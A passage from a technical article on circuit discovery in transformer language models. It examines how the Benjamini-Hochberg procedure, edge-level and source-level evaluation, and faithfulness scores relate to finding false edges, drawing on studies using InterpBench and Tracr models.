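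The extra edges contributed to the circuit's performance, but their effect wasn't specific to rare or common words. Only 1% to 2% of the extra edges appeared in all three extractions. Keeping the edges shared by at least three of the five types recovered at least 99% of the accuracy lost by keeping only those common to all five, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was unstable.

The method found separate mechanisms where they existed. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers either to copy a token from the prompt or to recall a memorised one, depending on a cue. In six models where the two rules used different components, the method extracted circuits that differed in structure and function.

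Keeping the edges that recur across extractions, as CIRCUS does across pruning settings, favours stable parts of the mechanism. But it can also remove interchangeable edges when the circuit needs one of them. Suppose any one of five edges will do, and each extraction picks one at random. Three extractions pick three different edges 48% of the time, and a majority vote then keeps none of them. Majority voting still raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in Bayat Makou and colleagues' study, so its benefits outweighed this problem there.

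The way researchers run a circuit can hide such gaps. An edge-level evaluation gives clean values only to the selected edges. A source-level evaluation keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if at least one of them is in the circuit. For the edges shared by all types of input, source-level evaluation raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

A source-level evaluation of a BH list would provide almost no evidence about which edges are correct. GPT-2 small has 157 sources, so a list with one edge from each would restore the entire model. Even 400 edges chosen at random would keep about 93% of the model's edges on average, because components in early layers have hundreds of outgoing edges.

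### What is a false edge if several circuits work?

Comparing a list with one reference circuit can make valid edges look false. In the largest Pythia model, pairs of circuits for the same type of input had an average Jaccard index of 0.385. At that index, two circuits of equal size share 56% of their edges, so a researcher who treated one as the truth would calculate a false discovery proportion of 44% for the other, although both do the task about equally well.

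BH doesn't require the circuit to be unique. Each edge's minimum-effect null hypothesis is either true or false in the full model, regardless of how many circuits can do the task. A false discovery is therefore a selected edge whose effect is too small under the stated intervention, whether or not the edge belongs to a particular circuit.

This makes the error rate meaningful but limits what we can conclude from the list. In the OR example, both edges are null under noising, although every working circuit must contain at least one of them. Conversely, a significant inhibitory edge may be absent from a small circuit that does the task well. A BH list therefore identifies edges with measurable effects in the full model. Whether an edge matters inside a particular circuit is a separate hypothesis. Bayat Makou and colleagues caution that an edge found in only one extraction may still matter in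 that circuit.

### Counting wrong edges in models with known circuits

Researchers can count wrong edges directly in models with known circuits. Shi and colleagues correctly found no unnecessary edges in the two Tracr circuits. But their test checks the edges of the correct circuit, so it doesn't show how many wrong edges a discovery method would add.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made circuits with a known share of wrong edges. They used four published circuits from ordinary language models and ten models from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to carry out known computations. In each reference circuit, they replaced either one component or between 5% and 75% of the components with others from outside the circuit, keeping its size the same. If the reference is correct, a circuit with 20% of its edges replaced has a false discovery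 proportion of 20%. Average performance generally fell as the share of replaced components rose.

The circuit that scored better on faithfulness wasn't always the better one. Geng and colleagues measured faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts, then used another 100 to check how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model. They compared a reference circuit with an altered one, and the table shows how often the one with the better faithfulness score matched the full model's answers on fewer prompts. The columns differ in what replaced the values on edges outside the circuit when they measured faithfulness.

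| Task | Values from another prompt | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| Comparing years | 1.7% | 1.7% | 55.6% |
| Python documentation | 8.7% | 14.0% | 29.3% |
| InterpBench task 93 | 1.1% | 0% | 71.7% |
| InterpBench task 97 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With values from another prompt, the wrongly preferred circuits in these comparisons gave the model's answer at most 1.5 percentage points less often on average. Some of these reversals may arise because KL divergence measures the whole distribution of predictions, while the check counts only the top answer. With zeros, the losses could be much larger, averaging 61 points for task 93. Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the unusual inputs a circuit receives when the rest of the model is missing. Restoring selected signals from the full model reversed 96 of 100 persistent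 errors they chose for this experiment.

The problem also affects circuits found by existing methods. Among circuits from EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP for the four language-model tasks, the worse of two equally large circuits had the higher faithfulness score in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. These comparisons used values from other prompts. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a BH list contains few wrong edges.

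Nikankin et al., Shi et al., Bayat Makou et al. and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* come closest to running BH on patching or attribution scores. Bayat Makou et al. used BH at the 0.05 level to compare groups of circuits, not to select edges. None of these four studies measured the false discovery rate of BH on edge scores in a model with a known circuit.

Measuring BH's false discovery rate would be fairly simple. A researcher could run BH on patching scores from an InterpBench model, calculate the proportion of selected edges that fall outside the known circuit, and repeat this with fresh samples of prompts. With 200 samples and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in this false discovery proportion, the average would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, which is accurate enough to distinguish a false discovery rate of 5% from one of 10%.

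Tracr models would be less suitable because their circuits perform exactly as well as the full model. The other edges therefore probably have no effect, in which case sampling noise couldn't produce false positives. In InterpBench, the reference circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3% to 100% of test cases, which suggests that edges outside them sometimes have small effects. A test against zero could select these edges, and comparing the selection with the reference circuit would then count real effects as errors. The researcher would therefore need a minimum-effect test.

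The reference circuit may also include edges that don't matter for the task. InterpBench's own evaluation keeps whole components, and Geng and colleagues found that keeping only the listed edges could omit part of the computation, so they kept every edge leaving each component in the circuit. A BH list that correctly left out the irrelevant edges would seem to have missed part of the circuit.
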